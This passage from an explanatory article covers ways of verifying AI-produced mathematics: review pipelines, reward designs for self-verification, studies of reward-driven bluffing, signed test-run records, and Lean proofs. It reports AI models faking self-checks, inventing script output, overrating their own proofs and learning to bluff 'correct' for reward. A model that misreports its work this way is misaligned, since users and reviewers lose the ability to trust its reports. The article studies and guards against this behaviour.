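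3. An independent program recomputes whatever can be computed. This numerical gate might use a random simulation for a claim about averages, or symbolic algebra for an identity.
4. A reviewer approves or rejects the result and records the verdict.

The second model's transcript, the script with its output, and the reviewer's verdict stay attached to the claim. A claim that lacks them goes on a list of open questions. For example, "a numerical check confirms the minimum" is not evidence until the script and output are attached.

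Koren tried three methods of designing incentives for a university grading system that adjusts for course difficulty. In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a single pass and produced the most finished-looking document, which stated and proved six results but included no numerical checks. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's claims and succeeded with three, including one that the payments would balance.

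The third method used several agents and a reviewer. Its output looked the roughest, with unproved steps flagged, but it included numerical checks. One check tested a proposed scheme meant to reward teachers for grading honestly, using five students and four courses. A teacher who always reported the expected average scored −1.130, higher than the honest teacher's −1.348, and the reviewer rejected the scheme.

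The single pass was the least checked of the three, but its results may still be correct. The multi-agent project separately arrived at the same central formula, although both used the same model and could share its mistakes. Koren tried only one problem and warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified.

An attached script may still test too little, as the finite element failures show. The model may also have invented the script's output, so someone has to rerun the script or compare the reported output with an execution log.

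### Rewarding models for finding their own errors

Models rewarded only for correct answers can keep making empty checks, so researchers have tried rewarding the checking itself. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training three small Qwen2.5 models in two ways. One version of each model earned rewards for solving mathematical problems, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. Half of the answers it judged were wrong, so approving every answer would have been correct only half the time.

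In each pair of figures below, the first is for the version trained to solve problems and the second for the version trained to judge answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on six maths tests | Average tokens per answer | Accuracy in judging another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% / 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 | 46.0% / 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% / 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 | 55.2% / 65.7% |
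| 7 billion | 38.9% / 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 | 68.8% / 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as the others and wrote much less. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average accuracy for the smallest model (22.7%) and the largest (40.3%).

Chen and colleagues use the term "fake verification" for empty self-checks like those Zhao and colleagues found in chains of thought. They believe the answers became shorter because their training made these checks rarer. They did not count fake checks, but they planted errors in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and found that the model trained to judge answers recovered more often than the one trained to solve problems.

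That is good evidence of better error-finding, at least in small models, but weaker evidence of more truthful reporting, because the reward never depended on whether a sentence such as "I checked this" was true. Solutions were also graded only on their final answers during training.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, extended the idea to whole proofs. When they asked an earlier version of their model to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier model easily found flaws. They then trained the model to give its own proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with an analysis of any faults. Provided that the answer was in the right format, its reward was

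0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and q is the quality of its analysis, from 0 to 1.

If the proof is worthless (s = 0) and the model claims that it is perfect (s′ = 1), the reward is 0. If the model admits the failure and explains it accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1. The model therefore gets some reward for admitting an error and much more for fixing it. Training that scores only the proof would give both the false claim and the admission a reward of 0.

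The formula doesn't encourage a model to express doubt, though. Suppose the model thinks the verifier has a 60% chance of scoring its proof 1 and a 40% chance of scoring it 0. If q is 1 whenever the self-assessment is right, claiming a perfect proof earns 60% of the available self-assessment reward on average. Claiming 0.5 earns at most half and claiming 0 earns 40%, so the model gets the most reward by claiming a perfect proof despite its doubt.

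The verifier could also misreport its checks, because its initial training rewarded it for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the faults it listed did not exist. The researchers trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and used its grades in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by this other model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

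After training, when the proof-writing model had not fully solved a problem, it typically identified real faults in its proof. The researchers do not report how often it did this. Their reward also concerns whether a proof is valid, so it would not directly penalise a false claim to have run a program.

### Rewards that can teach bluffing

Rewarding a statement that nobody can check may make false reports more common. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with models that judged whether a short Python program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program failed, and software could test that input. It could also answer "correct" and earn a fixed reward without any test.

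Suppose answering "correct" always earns 1 point, a working counterexample earns r points, and 70% of the model's counterexamples work. With r = 1, looking for a bug in a faulty program earns 0.7 points on average, so the model earns more by calling the program correct. With r = 2, looking for the bug earns 1.4 points on average, so the model earns more by being honest.

Comparing the average rewards for an honest attempt and a bluff at the start of training predicted most of the results on Python programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When the honest attempt earned more, no training run ended with the model almost always bluffing. But too large a reward for bug reports caused the opposite error. When the honest attempt earned three times as much reward as the bluff, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

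In the logic puzzles, software could check a justification for either answer. Models rewarded only for valid justifications, and so trained to provide evidence, gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the puzzles where other models learned to bluff. This training method is harder to apply to programs, because a test can show that a program is wrong but seldom that it is right.

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a reward that depends on whether the model's report is true. In one task, a model has to write part of a small software library and report the result of its last test run. One of the 17 tests contradicts the library's rules, so every correct solution fails it and the honest report is "failed". Software outside the model's reach signs a record of each command. A report with no matching test run scores 0 even if the code is right. The run must also have been on the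 final version of the code, which would catch a model that changed its code after testing it.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh confirms that honest solutions score 1 and that scripted cheats, such as faked test runs, score 0. The results so far come from testing existing Claude models, so it is not yet known whether training on this reward would make a model more truthful. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, licenses more tasks of this kind. For mathematics, developers would have to define what run would match a claim as vague as "I checked this numerically".

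### Stating what a computation was for

Researchers can prevent another misunderstanding by stating how much of a published result depends on a computation. *From Formulation to Articulation*, published in October 2026, proposes a four-level scale for this in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression.

| Level | Numerical work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N-0 | None, or only exploration that the proof does not use | Trying a few values of x² + 16/x before factorising |
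| N-1 | Decimal calculations, random samples or plots | Adding a million terms of the harmonic series |
| N-2 | A rigorous result from exact fractions, interval arithmetic or a complete search | Trying all 2,048 selections from eleven numbers |
| N-3 | An N-2 result that someone reproduced independently or verified formally | Repeating that search with a second program |

These examples, which are not from the paper, show why the level matters. The work on the harmonic series is N-1 and seems to support a false conclusion. A proof that needs no computation is N-0, so N-0 is not a bad grade.

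A second scale grades the reasoning. At A-0, neither an expert nor a proof assistant has checked all the essential steps. At A-1 the authors have checked them, at A-2 an independent expert has, and at A-3 they have been formally verified. A result needs both grades because a computation usually settles only part of a theorem, and an argument has to connect the computation to the rest.

A 2026 result by Papailiopoulos illustrates the difference. It concerns the binary deletion channel, a model of a connection that loses some of the bits sent through it without marking where they were. AI agents helped calculate the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, to within a hundredth of a bit. The accompanying code supports a grade of N-2. But Papailiopoulos said he did not fully understand the proof, so *From Formulation to Articulation* grades the reasoning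 A-0 and treats the result as provisional.

Different claims in the same paper can also need different grades. Mahdavifar and Beirami proved some of their claims without computation, settled another by complete enumeration, and searched for counterexamples to a conjecture by random sampling. They found none, but that search is only N-1 evidence, and the conjecture remains open.

These grades depend on what researchers disclose. *From Formulation to Articulation* could not assign every grade because several of the papers contained too little information. An author could also report N-2 in good faith after relying on a model's false claim to have completed an exact search. Only N-3 requires someone to repeat the computation or verify it formally.

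### Machine-checked proof

With a proof assistant such as Lean, a reader doesn't have to trust the model on any step. The author or model writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

In 2026, Soysal proved another result about the deletion channel in this way, using Claude and GPT models as development tools. If the channel loses a share d of the bits, where d is at least 0.65 but less than 1, its capacity is at most (1 − d)/4. A channel that loses 80% of its bits can therefore carry at most 0.05 bits of information for each bit sent. *From Formulation to Articulation* grades this result A-3 and N-3, because the Lean proof covers both the argument and the exact computation. Even if a model had falsely claimed to have tested the bound in Python, the theorem would not depend on that claim.

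The formal statement still has to match the intended one. For the triangle problem, a model might write a Lean theorem that covers only triangles with a = b. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but the theorem would leave out most triangles. Smaller mistakes can also change the meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what its author intended.

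In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025), a person compares the assumptions and conclusion of the formal theorem with those of the original. If they match and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true. The model's ordinary-language proof may still be unsound, because it may differ from the formal one. A reader should also confirm that the formal proof has no placeholders for missing steps and adds no unproved assumptions.

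The label "Lean-verified" may also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI has published two related manuscripts, written by one of its models, about information in noisy data. The accompanying Lean note covers the main result of one but not the full theorem of the other.

Formalisation takes effort. In November 2025, Le Duc and Liberti reported that formalising their proofs was taking much longer than expected and told readers not to treat any of them as correct yet. Models have since become much better at writing formal proofs, but chatbots still normally answer everyday questions, such as a request for the minimum of an expression, in ordinary prose.

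### With only the model's answer

A reader who has only the model's written answer can start by crossing out every sentence that says something was checked. If the remaining argument proves the result, it doesn't matter whether the check took place. Otherwise, the reader can see where the gap is and ask for what is missing.

Suppose a model gives 3 as the maximum of a²b + b²c + c²a for non-negative a, b and c that add up to 3, and reports that a numerical check confirms this. The expression does equal 3 at a = b = c = 1, but it equals 4 at a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, so the answer is wrong. Unequal values and values at the edge of the permitted range are worth testing, because models often test only the case where all the variables are equal. Even if the answer passes these tests, the reader still needs a proof that covers all the other values.

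A reader can quickly test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, and a supposed counterexample by checking that it meets every condition of the claim it is meant to refute. For a large calculation, a separate calculator or a short program is more reliable than the model's assurance.

If the model says that it ran code, the reader can look for a record of the run in the product. If there is none, the reader can ask for the complete script and run it elsewhere. Changing the claimed answer, for example from a minimum of 12 to 13, and running the script again can show whether the script tests the claim at all.

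Challenging the model is less useful than pasting the solution, without its claims of verification, into a new conversation and asking for the first step that doesn't follow or for a counterexample. The reader can then check the specific objection, which may be wrong.

Users can also make an honest answer easier by asking the model, in the original request, to separate what it proved, what it computed with a tool and what it is guessing, and by telling it that "unresolved" is an acceptable answer. The model may still label a guess as a proof, so anyone who plans to rely on the result should check the steps it depends on or ask someone who can.
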